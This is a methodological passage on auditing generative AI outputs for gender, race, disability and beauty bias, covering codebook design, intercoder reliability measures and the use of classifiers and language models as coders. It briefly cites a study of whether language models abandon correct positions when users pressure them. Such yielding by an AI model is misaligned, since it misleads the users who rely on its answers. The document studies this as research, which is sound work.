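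A refusal contains no people or scenes, so it is left out of a table that has rows only for people. It needs a row in a separate table of requests. Döring and colleagues code whether the generator returned an image or a blocking message, and count a block as an error only if the request was legitimate. They therefore have to decide which requests are legitimate before anyone sees the outputs. A model can also comply in part, for instance by writing the storyboard but leaving out the bleach the prompt asked for. Elhosary coded whether each image matched its prompt as "yes", "partially" or "no". More than half matched only partially, and for those, coders looked for bias only in what the prompt had not specified.

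### Perceived gender and race

Unlike an actor in a commercial, whose gender and ancestry viewers may guess wrongly, a generated person has neither, so coders can only record how the person appears. Döring and colleagues therefore use the codes "female-appearing", "male-appearing" and "non-binary or gender-diverse-appearing", plus 99 for "not codable". Weinmann and colleagues used only two categories because they thought coders could hardly identify a nonbinary person by sight. Neither scheme can show how often a model depicts nonbinary people who look like women or men.

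The *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook* notes that the gender codes represent only the annotator's view, and it includes a code for "unable to distinguish". It handles race less carefully. It offers ten categories, most of them defined by where a person's ancestors came from, and the definition of Indigenous requires self-identification and acceptance by a community. No generated person can meet those definitions, and coders have no "cannot tell" option, so they have to guess. Skin tone is easier to defend because it is visible. The codebook has coders match it to a printed ten-step scale and then reduce the result to light, medium or dark. But skin tone can't replace perceived race if the claim is about how viewers will classify people.

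Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, had GPT-3.5 write 360 short stories about a day in the life of a person in one of nine professions and one of four countries. They classified each main character as male or female from pronouns, names and descriptive language, and judged ambiguous stories individually instead of excluding them. Pronouns are good evidence, but descriptive language is not, because a coder who takes "gentle" as a sign of a woman will then find that the model writes women as gentle. The storyboard auditor should code gender only from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother", use "not stated" when a character has none of these, and record first names in a separate column.

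Coding pictures can lead to the same circular reasoning. If coders recognize women partly by long hair and skirts, they will find that most generated women have long hair and wear skirts, and they may code a short-haired woman in trousers as a man. Weinmann and colleagues avoided this when they measured faces by taking the gender from the prompt, which asked for a man or a woman. An auditor who needs portrayals whose gender the prompt didn't specify can't do this, but can at least have one group of coders judge gender from the face alone, with hair and clothes masked, and another group code the hair and clothes.

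### One entry in full

Dauria repeatedly asked McArthur and Resko for their codebook and never received it, so he had to guess how they had applied their categories. A codebook entry should contain enough detail for a stranger to code the same way. The entry below, for the storyboard example, is invented.

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Variable and unit | Does housework; one code for each person in a storyboard |
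| Definition | The person cleans, washes or tidies a home or something in it. Cooking and child care do not count. |
| Codes | 1 = does housework; 0 = does not; 9 = cannot tell |
| Decision rule | Use 1 if the person performs the work in any scene, however briefly. Holding the product, talking about cleaning or standing in a clean room is not enough. Paid cleaners working in a home count. |
| Example of 1 | "Maria wipes down the worktop." |
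| Example of 0 | "Tom holds up the spray and explains how it works." |
| Borderline case | Tom wipes up some juice and makes the stain worse, and Maria then does it properly. Both get 1. Record the correction under "corrected by another person". |
| Cannot tell | Use 9 if the storyboard reports housework but not who does it, as in "the family gets the house ready". Do not guess from who usually does such work. |

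The decision rule matters most. Without it, one coder might give Tom a 1 for demonstrating the spray while another required him to clean a whole surface. The share of men recorded as doing housework depends on which threshold the coders use, and neither is right in itself. A low threshold like this one overstates men's contribution if the model tends to give them a single token wipe, so the auditor should also record the number of scenes in which each person works.

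Coders should use 9 only when information is missing. If a pair of gloved hands scrubs a sink, the coder knows that somebody is doing housework, so that person gets 1 here and "not stated" for gender. Coders who hesitate between 0 and 1 should apply the decision rule and leave a note instead of using 9. If many notes concern the same situation, the entry needs another borderline case.

Döring and colleagues derived their codebook from their research questions and earlier studies, then refined it with example images. The auditor can do the same with storyboards from outside the 400, then finalize the codebook before coding begins. Any later change to an entry means recoding the storyboards already coded.

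### What counting misses

Manifest content is what is visible in an output, such as a skirt or a mop. Latent content is meaning that a coder has to infer, such as whether a woman appears sexualized or subordinate. The codebook by Döring and colleagues contains both. Rules are easier to write for manifest content, but people usually object to the latent meaning.

An auditor can often replace a latent code with several manifest ones. For example, coders can judge whether the woman in a storyboard is subordinate by recording who explains the product, who corrects whom and who has the last line. Each answer is easy to check, but together they can still fail to capture a storyboard's meaning. Suppose that in two storyboards a man explains a spray to a woman who is wiping a table. In one, he is simply the expert. In the other, she invented the spray, and the joke is that he doesn't know. The two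 storyboards may get identical codes although their meanings are opposite.

Researchers who use mixed designs respond to this objection by reading a set closely as well as counting its features. Elhosary did both with images that DALL-E 3 made in August 2024 on seven news topics, including poverty, migration and the Gaza war. The study used 35 neutral prompts, 35 that asked for a particular slant, and 230 counter prompts written in response to stereotypes in earlier images. Elhosary first looked for recurring themes, then counted features such as gender, age and setting.

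In the counts, 74.6% of the images showed men when the prompt didn't specify gender. Close reading revealed details that such a count can't capture. When the prompt specified refugee women fleeing in a small boat, the model drew women sitting passively while men rowed. Counting women would have made this result look like a success. When the prompt specified men, they steered the boat themselves. In another case, Elhosary added the word "hopeful" to a prompt about a poor family in a food line, and the people changed from dark-skinned and ragged to lighter-skinned, well-groomed and blue-eyed.

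A few striking examples don't establish how common a pattern is, so the themes still need counts. Elhosary's scheme codes roles as active or passive, and 55.4% of the coded images were passive. But that figure combines women and men, so it doesn't show whether the boat example is typical. Testing the theme would require coding each person's gender and role in the same row.

The overall counts also need caution because most of the prompts were reactions to earlier outputs, so the totals partly reflect the path Elhosary took through the topics. And if the four images from each prompt always received the same codes, the 836 images behind the gender figure amount to 209 prompts, of which 156 produced images of men. In that case, men are still a large majority, but the paper's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the images as independent.

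Before finishing the codebook, the storyboard auditor could have two people read 40 storyboards closely and write down whatever strikes them. If both notice that men's cleaning tends to be a joke, the auditor can add an entry for whether a character's cleaning goes wrong and have coders apply it to all 400. For some observations, such as an ironic tone, it may be impossible to write a rule that two coders can follow. The auditor can report those with examples and the number of storyboards in which the readers noticed them, but shouldn't use that number to estimate how common they are in the whole set.

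## Training coders and measuring their agreement

Intercoder reliability is the degree to which independent coders using the same codebook give the same codes to the same material. Even with written rules, two coders may code the same storyboard differently. If this happens often, the audit's figures depend on who coded which storyboards.

Published content analyses have often left readers unable to check how well the coders agreed. In *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) examined 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998 and found that only 69% reported any intercoder reliability. Of those that did, 59% gave no figures for specific variables, which matters because an overall average can hide a variable on which the coders barely agreed.

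### Practice, a random test and later checks

Coders should first practice on material that resembles the study's outputs but won't be part of it. The auditor could generate 60 extra storyboards from other requests in the company's files. The coders code a batch separately and compare their codes, and the auditor rewrites the codebook entries that caused problems. The coders then need a new batch, because agreement on storyboards they have just discussed may only show that they remember the discussion. Once a batch goes well, Lombard and colleagues recommend a formal pilot test on about 30 units, which the coders code without consulting each other.

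The codebook has to include whatever the coders settle in discussion. Lacy and colleagues note that coders mostly receive their training orally and that what they agree on may go unrecorded. Such a team can reach high agreement through habits that a stranger with the same codebook wouldn't share. At least one coder should therefore not have written the codebook, since its author has in effect had more training than anyone else. Lacy and colleagues also prefer three or more coders to two. With three, the auditor can compare three pairs and see whether one coder disagrees with the other two or all three disagree with one another.

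When coding of the 400 storyboards begins, the coders work separately, but all of them code a shared reliability sample, which the auditor should draw at random. Lacy and colleagues advise against setting its size as a percentage of the material, because 7% of 500 outputs is only 35, while 7% of 10,000 is 700, which is probably more than anyone needs. Lombard and colleagues had earlier recommended at least 50 units or 10% of the full sample, and rarely more than 300. Every category of every variable also has to occur in the reliability sample. If none of its storyboards shows a visible disability, the auditor should keep drawing at random until some do.

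Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that the units in the test must be independent. Five storyboards from one prompt don't meet this requirement, because a single misunderstanding about drain cleaner can produce five disagreements. The auditor should therefore spread the sample over all 80 prompts.

According to Lacy and colleagues, coders who fail the test at this stage can't try again on the same outputs, because their second attempt would not be independent of their first. The auditor then has to find new coders or drop the variable, which is the main reason to practice until the codebook works.

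Coders' standards can also drift. After reading 300 storyboards, a coder may start to count a man holding a cloth as a man cleaning. If the work takes more than about two months, Lacy and colleagues suggest testing agreement between coders a second time and also testing intracoder reliability, which is a coder's agreement with their own earlier codes. Coders who work irregularly should have the intracoder test after a month.

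Coders will still disagree on some storyboards in the reliability sample, but the auditor needs one code for each. Lacy and colleagues recommend choosing between the coders' values at random. If the codebook's author decides, or the coders talk until they agree, one person's bias can enter the data. Lacy and colleagues also want researchers to name the variables that failed and say how they divided the work, so that another team can learn from the failure.

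### From percent agreement to alpha

Percent agreement is the share of units to which two coders gave the same code. Lombard and colleagues show that it can be high by chance alone. In their example, two coders each say yes to 90 of 100 units. Both say yes to 81 and both say no to 1, so they agree on 82%. Two people who said yes at random 90% of the time would also be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the units, so the coders' agreement is no better than chance.

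Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines his coefficient as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for two coders and simple categories is the share of units they code differently. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the codes had nothing to do with the units. It is the chance that two codes drawn at random from a pool of both coders' codes differ.

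In Krippendorff's smallest example, Meg and Owen each judge ten items as 0 or 1. They differ on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Their 20 codes include 14 zeros and 6 ones, and the chance that two codes drawn at random from the 20 differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen agreed on 60% of the items, which is hardly better than chance.

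For two coders and two categories, the formula simplifies to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where d is the number of units on which the coders disagree, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of no and yes codes, and n is the total number of codes, which is twice the number of units. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce. It is negative when they do worse than that.

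The general form of alpha also works for more than two coders, for missing codes and for ordered scales, where a three-step disagreement counts more than a one-step disagreement. In the worked example by Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rate newspaper articles on a political race by how competitive the challenger seems, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Most of their disagreements are one step apart. Alpha is 0.76 when disagreements are weighted by distance and 0.48 when they all count the same. An auditor who has coders record apparent age by decade should also weight by distance, since mistaking a 30-year-old for a 40-year-old is a smaller error than mistaking her for a 70-year-old.

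*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields. Kappa also corrects for chance, but it uses each coder's own frequencies, whereas alpha pools them. The two coefficients are usually close, but they differ when one coder is more lenient than the other. In an invented example, two coders disagree on 60 of 200 storyboards, and each says yes to 100. Both coefficients are 0.40. If coder A instead says yes in all 60 disputed cases, A has 130 yes codes and B has 70. Alpha remains 0.40, but kappa rises to 0.45, even though the disagreement is now systematic. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a reason not to use kappa for reliability. This matters in an audit because a lenient coder can shift the whole result.

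### Six disagreements in 200 storyboards

Now suppose two coders record whether any character has a visible disability in 200 of the storyboards. Both say yes in 2, they disagree on 6, and both say no in 192. They agree on 97%. The 400 codes include 10 yeses and 390 noes, so

α = 1 − 399 × 6 / (10 × 390) = 0.39

On another variable, such as whether a woman speaks first, the same coders might also disagree on 6 storyboards but both answer yes for 97 and no for the other 97. Alpha is then 1 − 399 × 6 / (200 × 200), or 0.94.

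Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 for cases like the disability variable. For two categories, it is

AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), with E = 2p(1 − p)

A is the share of units on which the coders agree, p is the share of yes codes in the pool, and E is the agreement Gwet attributes to chance. For the disability codes, p is 10/400, E is 0.049, and AC1 is 0.97.

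| | Visible disability | Woman speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / disagree / both no | 2 / 6 / 192 | 97 / 6 / 97 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa (each coder says yes in 3 of the 6) | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Gwet derives his E from a model of how coders guess. He assumes that a coder knows the right answer for most units and guesses on the rest, and that a guess matches the other coder's code half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from the codes as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when yes and no are equally common and close to 0 when nearly all codes are the same. E is half this estimate because half of the guesses are assumed to match.

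Alpha can also take the form (A − E) / (1 − E), but in a large sample its chance agreement, E, is 1 − 2p(1 − p). For the same 400 codes, chance agreement is therefore about 95% by Krippendorff's method and about 5% by Gwet's.

### Krippendorff's side and Gwet's

In Gwet's model, a coder who guesses says yes half the time, so 400 codes with only 10 yeses can't contain much guessing. Krippendorff defines chance as assigning codes at their observed frequencies, without regard to the units. His definition fits a bored coder better, because someone who has learned that disability is rare in these storyboards will write "no" nearly every time rather than half the time.

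AC1 can't detect such coders. If two people each say yes to a random 2.5% of the storyboards without reading any, they will agree on about 95% of them. Alpha will be about 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be 0.95. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because coders see hundreds of similar outputs and soon know what to expect.

Gwet's strongest argument is that if coders are right equally often on units with the trait and units without it, their percent agreement doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but their kappa does. So does Scott's pi, which is nearly identical to alpha for two coders. These measures can therefore make coders look unreliable because of the material they received, which seems unfair. By Gwet's formula, two coders who are each right 98% of the time get a kappa of 0.92 when half the units have the trait and 0.48 when 2% do. In his example of 125 people, two raters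 agree on 94% and pi is −0.03.

In the 2% case, the coders are as accurate as before, but their yes codes are less reliable. If 200 of 10,000 storyboards show a disability, a coder who is right 98% of the time will find 196 of them but will also wrongly code yes for 196 of the other 9,800. Half of the yes codes are then wrong, so a kappa of 0.48 is an appropriate warning for anyone who wants to study the storyboards that show a disability.

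Whether an alpha of 0.39 is a problem therefore depends on what the auditor is claiming. In the 200 storyboards, both coders saw a disability in 2 and at least one coder saw it in 8. The true share is between 1% and 4%, unless both coders made the same mistakes. If the comparison standard is 10%, disability is underrepresented however the six disputed cases are resolved, and an auditor who dropped the variable because of its low alpha would discard a sound finding. But only two undisputed cases would support a claim about how the storyboards portray disabled characters.

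Lacy and colleagues point to the same problem in television research, where for years the finding was that minority groups and old people were almost absent. When percent agreement is high and alpha is low, they recommend reporting AC1 instead of alpha, though they leave open whether it could replace alpha in other cases. They also summarize Krippendorff's response, in which he suggested that variables with little variation may not be very important, that the researchers may not have known their material well enough, and that the reliability test may have included too few of the rare cases. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004), in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, rejected the suspicion that their own data had been coded carelessly and insisted that the rare characteristics really were rare.

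Krippendorff's doubt about the importance of such variables doesn't fit an audit meant to detect absence. His advice to stratify the reliability sample, so that coders meet the rare category often enough, is more useful. The auditor could draw extra storyboards from those that a word search has flagged. If half of the test storyboards then show a disability, coders who are right 98% of the time will score 0.92 for agreement. That score would confirm that they can recognize a disability, but it would not apply to the full set, where half of their yes codes would still be wrong.

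Coefficients for rare categories are also imprecise. If one coder had changed a no to a yes on one of the six disputed storyboards, alpha would have been 0.53 instead of 0.39. According to AgreeStat, Gwet's site, the standard error of a kappa-type coefficient stays above 0.3 for some patterns of ratings, however many units the coders rate. An auditor should therefore publish the counts, including how the six disagreements split between the coders, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

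### How much agreement is enough

According to Lacy and colleagues, Krippendorff would rely on variables with an alpha above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. Lacy and colleagues ask for more than 0.8 except in truly exploratory work, and would drop anything below 0.7. Lombard and colleagues accept 0.9 nearly always, 0.8 in most situations and 0.7 in some exploratory studies. Landis and Koch were more lenient in 1977, describing anything from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". Lacy and colleagues concede that all such levels are somewhat arbitrary.

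One way to interpret alpha is to calculate how much coding errors change a measured difference between groups. If a variable splits about evenly and coders err at random, equally often in both directions and for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the square root of alpha. Random errors therefore hide differences more than they create them. A true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 18 at an alpha of 0.8, to 15.5 at 0.6 and to 9 at 0.2.

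Errors that coders share are more dangerous, and no agreement coefficient can detect them. If both coders are quicker to label picking up a cloth as housework when a woman does it than when a man does, they can agree perfectly and still report a gender gap that isn't in the storyboards.

Since alpha is estimated from a sample, the auditor should also check its margin of error. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.8 and about a 1% probability that it is below 0.7. The data would meet the lenient standard but not the strict one.

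An auditor should be wary of rules that offer a choice of agreement measures. In their own review, Lombard and colleagues accepted a variable if alpha was at least 0.7 or, failing that, if percent agreement was at least 90%. The two imaginary coders who record disability without reading the storyboards would pass this rule with 95% agreement.

In their study of Sora 2's videos about depression, Flathers and colleagues used kappa to measure their two coders' agreement on all 100 videos. In their codebook, they planned to exclude fields with insufficient reliability but set no cutoff. The table lists some of the results from highest to lowest.

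| Variable | Kappa | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.00 | Kept |
| Posture | 0.89 | Kept |
| Recovery or no recovery | 0.69 | Kept |
| Objects overall | 0.61 | Kept |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.53 | Dropped |
| Facial expression | 0.49 | Dropped |
| Age | 0.38 | Kept |
| Hoodies | 0.29 | Kept |
| Rain | 0.23 | Kept |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.20 | Dropped |

These decisions don't follow from a single cutoff, but some are easy to defend. The coders agreed on age in 89% of cases, and kappa was low because nearly all the figures seemed to be between 20 and 30. As with disability in the storyboards, the coding supports the claim that almost everybody is young but can't reliably identify the exceptions.

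The study's main finding, a gap of 32 videos between the app and the developer interface, depends on the recovery variable. That variable's reliability of 0.69 is below the 0.7 minimum that Lacy and colleagues set, but dropping it would have been a mistake. The coders disagreed on 15% of the videos. Even if the codes used in the analysis were wrong for all 15 and every error had widened the gap, correcting them would only shrink it from 32 videos to 17. The coders originally recorded whether a video's mood got worse, but they agreed poorly on that, so the researchers merged those videos with the ones that had no change. This made the variable more reliable, but the researchers could no longer report how often the videos show depression deepening.

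The object counts, such as 194 hoodies and 83 instances of rain, are harder to defend. Flathers and colleagues explain that one coder tagged common items more exhaustively while the other concentrated on distinctive ones, and the counts come from the more exhaustive coder. They also merged sweaters, T-shirts and other shirts into the hoodie category before measuring agreement. It is believable that hoodies and rain recur in these videos, but the other coder's counts would have been different. Clearer instructions on which objects to tag could probably have fixed this, since the two coders agreed well on mugs (0.93) and mirrors (0.90).

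Both coders co-wrote the study, so their agreement doesn't show how well someone outside the team could apply the codebook. However, the researchers published the agreement figures for every variable, including the three they dropped. Nobody could check their decisions without those figures.

### Who should code

Hayes and Krippendorff want coders to be common enough that another team can find similar ones and repeat the work. This is the right standard for many variables, such as whether Maria wipes the worktop, which any careful reader can record. But some variables require knowledge that most coders lack, and others depend on how a person feels about what they see.

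Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, tested an evaluation in which people judge generated images of their own culture. They had planned a benchmark based on a long list of cultural features, but they first held workshops with 34 people from several continents, and participants with expertise in cultural studies warned them against a universal test. They then generated 312 images by running 13 prompts three times for each of eight countries. The images showed people, breakfasts, birthday parties and other subjects. For each country, a member of the research team and a small group of outside evaluators, 16 in all, rated how realistic and coherent each image was, how satisfied they were with it and how it made them feel. They also recorded whether it was stereotypical and whether it was demeaning.

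Average alpha across the questions ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani group. Those values are below every threshold above, but the evaluators had no decision rules to follow. They judged the images against expectations they had written themselves, so a low alpha mainly shows that members of one culture can see the same picture differently.

The Swiss group had one evaluator from the German-speaking part of the country and two from the French-speaking part. For a generated picture of a Swiss man in Bavarian lederhosen, the French speakers rated coherence at 5 and 4 out of 5, and the German speaker rated it at 1. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member living in Nigeria, found some pictures of people demeaning, but the two men did not. In the South Korean group, only the youngest participant objected to what she saw as a repeated display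 of double eyelids, a feature associated with beauty standards. The Irish and Pakistani groups had relatively high agreement, and each consisted of women of similar age.

This suggests that coders' backgrounds change their codes, but the evidence is weak. With three people in a group, nobody can tell whether the Nigerian evaluator's judgment reflected her gender, her country of residence or her personal taste. The South Korean participant who objected to the eyelids was a member of the research team, while the two who did not object were 57 and from outside the team, so her work on stereotypes may explain her objection as much as her age does.

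Two of the Swiss figures are misleading. Kiden and colleagues report an alpha of 1.00 for both the stereotype and the demeaning question, because the Swiss evaluators called every image stereotypical and none demeaning. But when all codes are the same, Dₒ and Dₑ are both zero and alpha is undefined. We can't tell from such data whether the evaluators would have agreed on an image that deserved a different answer. Without those two entries, the Swiss average falls from 0.29 to 0.01.

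Choosing coders who resemble each other tends to raise agreement, and a high alpha from such a group may only mean that the auditor excluded the people who would have objected. The auditor should therefore describe the coders when reporting their agreement. Kiden and colleagues ask evaluators to write a short statement about themselves, including their age and relation to the culture.

### Bad rules and different readings

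Two coders may disagree because the codebook is unclear, or because they understand the rule equally well but see different things in the output. The auditor should respond differently in each case, so it helps to find out why they disagreed.

Intracoder reliability, the consistency of a coder's own judgments over time, can help explain why coders disagree. The auditor can have coders recode some of their storyboards a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier codes. If a coder contradicts herself about whether a character is demeaned, she probably has no stable rule to apply. If two coders each repeat their earlier answers and still disagree with each other, they have different standards or interpret the storyboards differently.

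The pattern of disagreement can help explain its cause. When one coder records more of everything, the instructions haven't made clear how much evidence is needed to record a feature. When disagreements follow region, age or gender, and coders with the same background agree among themselves, the outputs probably mean different things to people from different backgrounds. The auditor needs several coders from each background to detect this, because two people who differ in age will also differ in many other ways.

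The auditor can then rewrite the entry and have the coders apply it to new storyboards. If agreement rises, the old rule was at fault. This test might show that the coders disagreed about the lederhosen because of a gap in the codebook. Once the auditor adds that lederhosen are Bavarian, French-speaking coders can mark the mistake as easily as the German speaker did. A rule to record every double eyelid could also make coders agree about the eyelids, but it would not settle whether the pictures demean anyone.

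The difficulty of a judgment does not by itself justify low agreement. Lacy and colleagues report repeatedly achieving agreement above 0.8 on whether a text leans toward or against its subject, a judgment that requires interpretation. When agreement is low, an auditor should therefore suspect the coding rule first and revise it. The auditor should conclude that the coders read the texts differently only if revising the rule fails to raise agreement.

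If they do differ, choosing a value at random is no longer suitable, because each code is someone's considered answer. Random choice works only for errors, which have no meaning of their own. A majority vote is worse because, in a group of two men and one woman, it would delete every objection that only the woman raised.

For the storyboards, the auditor could have four women and four men separately judge whether each scene in which someone corrects a cleaner is demeaning, then report the percentage of scenes each group found demeaning and how well its members agreed. If the women find 30% of the scenes demeaning and the men 10%, an average of 20% would describe neither group's view.

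## Using models as coders and correcting their errors

People would need months to code 6,000 storyboards, one for every request the company in the invented example has on file, while a language model with the same codebook could finish in an afternoon. But a model that miscodes standing beside a sink as housework will tend to repeat the mistake in similar scenes, and coding more storyboards won't average it out. The auditor therefore needs people to code some of the same storyboards to measure the model's errors and correct the results.

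### Classifiers, image-text matching and language models

Many audits of generated images use face classifiers, programs trained on labeled photographs to assign gender, race and age. FairFace and DeepFace are two common ones. They are fast, but their categories are fixed. FairFace, for instance, labels every face male or female. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* treats these labels as a measure of how a model visually encodes gender.

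Image-text matching is more flexible. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The auditor writes a phrase for each category, such as "the face of a woman" and "the face of a man", and CLIP picks the closest one. To add a category, the auditor only has to write another phrase. But CLIP can't follow a decision rule, and it will pick the closest phrase even if none of them fits.

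A language model, or a vision-language model for images, can work from the codebook itself, including its borderline cases and its "cannot tell" code. According to Smith and colleagues, audits that query vision-language models about images have begun to cover disability and personality traits as well as gender and race. The auditor can also make wrong codes easier to spot by requiring a quotation from the output for every code, as Parikh (2026) did in *Conduct Under Pressure*.

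*Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (Taka, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested several coders on photographs of people of all ages.

| Coder | Gender correct | Age correct (nine bands) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 78% | 27% |
| CLIP with phrases | 95% | 40% |
| CLIP with an added classifier | 96% | 60% |

These figures don't carry over to other pictures. On 1,832 generated faces, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that DeepFace classified gender correctly 93% of the time, while FairFace and CLIP exceeded 99%. The researchers asked the generator for groups such as three Black women and treated the prompt as the correct label for every face. This avoids the need for hand coding, but people the prompt asks for may be easier to classify than people the model includes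 unprompted.

Their figure of about 96% for race covers only four categories. They left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that FairFace frequently labeled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. An auditor who relied on FairFace could report Indian people in a set that contains none.

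Software can also change the unit of analysis without anybody noticing. Taka and colleagues' tool counts faces in film frames, so a character on screen for an hour counts far more than one who appears for a minute. When they showed 30 people a chart in which 27% of the appearances in a film were female, seven thought it meant that 27% of the cast were female.

### Consistent coders can be consistently wrong

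A face classifier gives the same picture the same label every time, so its intracoder reliability is perfect. If it mislabels a short-haired woman as a man, it will do so on every run. Repeating the coding reveals only inconsistent labels, so it would miss this error.

A second model is a limited check on the first, because models learn from overlapping material and can share mistakes. Parikh audited how 60 language models behave when a user pressures them to give up a correct position. Six models from three companies applied the codebook to every conversation, and three people coded 50 of them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 among the models and 0.46 among the people.

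The models were more consistent than the people, but their agreement with Parikh's final codes varied widely. Kappa was 0.87 for whether a model kept its position and gave a warning, and 0.21 for whether it kept its position and explained why. Parikh also tried and rejected another revision of the codebook, which would have looked like an improvement to an auditor who measured only agreement between models. It made the models agree more with each other but no more with any of the people.

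The final codes are not fully independent of the models either. Parikh decided on them while looking at how the models had split, and three or more models had already proposed 112 of the 113 codes that Parikh accepted. However, Parikh's revisions to two of the codes greatly increased agreement with a student who had never seen the models' answers, which supports the final codes.

Tests in which models supply the reference labels need similar care. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) has models sort 1,000 synthetic social media posts about research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. A post got a reference label only if three leading models all agreed on it, and Haman then checked the labels. The best low-cost models matched 97–99% of them. This is impressive, but dropping the posts on which the leading models disagreed probably removed many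 of the hard ones.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make a good case for trusting models more. They took one coding task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers and 13 language models coded the texts separately with identical instructions. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions increased agreement for both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't automatically prefer the human code whenever a person and a model differ.

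An auditor can accept this and still need human codes. Two coders can make errors equally often, but if one errs at the same rate for women and men and the other errs mostly on women, only the second will create a gender gap. Nakamura and colleagues' practical suggestion to have people review the texts on which models disagree is more useful here, because it helps to find gaps in the codebook. Those texts are unusually hard, so their error rate doesn't apply to the whole set.

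### Scoring the beauty of 51,300 generated faces

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) found that software and people can disagree even about the direction of a trend. The researchers audited 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Each full prompt asked for a person facing the camera and combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national terms with "female" or "male" and one of eight occupations. No prompt mentioned looks. With five pictures per combination, plus prompts that left out one of the terms, they collected 51,300 faces. They compared these with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections.

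Three programs scored every face for attractiveness. SCUT, which the team had chosen in advance as the primary measure, was trained on ratings that people in China gave to Asian and white faces. MEBeauty was trained on ratings of a multi-ethnic collection of faces. SwinFace was trained on celebrity photographs and labels faces with attributes, including "attractive". On average, the generated faces scored higher than the photographs by 1.23 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on SwinFace. Averaged over SCUT and MEBeauty, 23% of the generated faces scored above the median professional fashion model. For faces generated from prompts for women, the figure was 37%.

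The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison photographs. On SCUT, it was 1.98 standard deviations against a collection of standardized portraits from Chicago, but only 0.06 against the MEBeauty collection.

The team then had 550 American adults rate 760 of the generated faces and 614 of the photographs from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated faces averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The software and the people mostly agreed on this, but they disagreed about successive releases of Midjourney.

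| Midjourney release | Gap to photographs, average of three programs (standard deviations) | Gap to photographs, human ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Version 7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Version 8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |

An auditor using only the software would have concluded that Midjourney had more than halved the gap, but according to the human raters, the gap had grown. The increase they found between versions 6 and 8 is too large to attribute to chance, although versions 7 and 8 are indistinguishable. The results may differ partly because people rated only 112 Midjourney faces, cropped to hide the hair and clothes, while the software's trend covers the full set. But the software and the raters also disagreed about Google's Nano Banana Pro. On average, the programs scored its faces half a standard deviation below the photographs, while people rated them 0.37 points above.

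Earlier tests of the programs had not shown this problem. SCUT's scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings on photographs from its own collection that it had not trained on. On the audit's images, the correlation was 0.48, just under the minimum of 0.50 that the team had set beforehand. Different raters may explain some of the drop, since Americans judged the audit's images. Alvero and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that programs trained on photographs may miss what makes newer generated faces appealing. They based their claims about what people find attractive on the human ratings alone, and used the software mainly to compare generators and groups.

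In the comparison by race, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than faces from prompts for Black people in every generator, on both SCUT and MEBeauty. The scoring programs could have been biased toward white faces, so the team also scored the photographs.

| Difference between white and Black faces, on each program's own scale | SCUT | MEBeauty | SwinFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
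| Generated faces | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The difference is much larger among the generated faces, so a general preference for white faces can't account for all of it. The team also compared each group's generated faces with photographs of the same group. White faces gained more from generation than Black faces did, by 0.45 to 0.73 standardized units depending on the program. A fixed bonus for white faces can't explain this, because it would apply to the photographs too and cancel out. As Alvero and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't rule out that a program scores the same improvement, such as smoother skin, higher on a white face than on a Black one.

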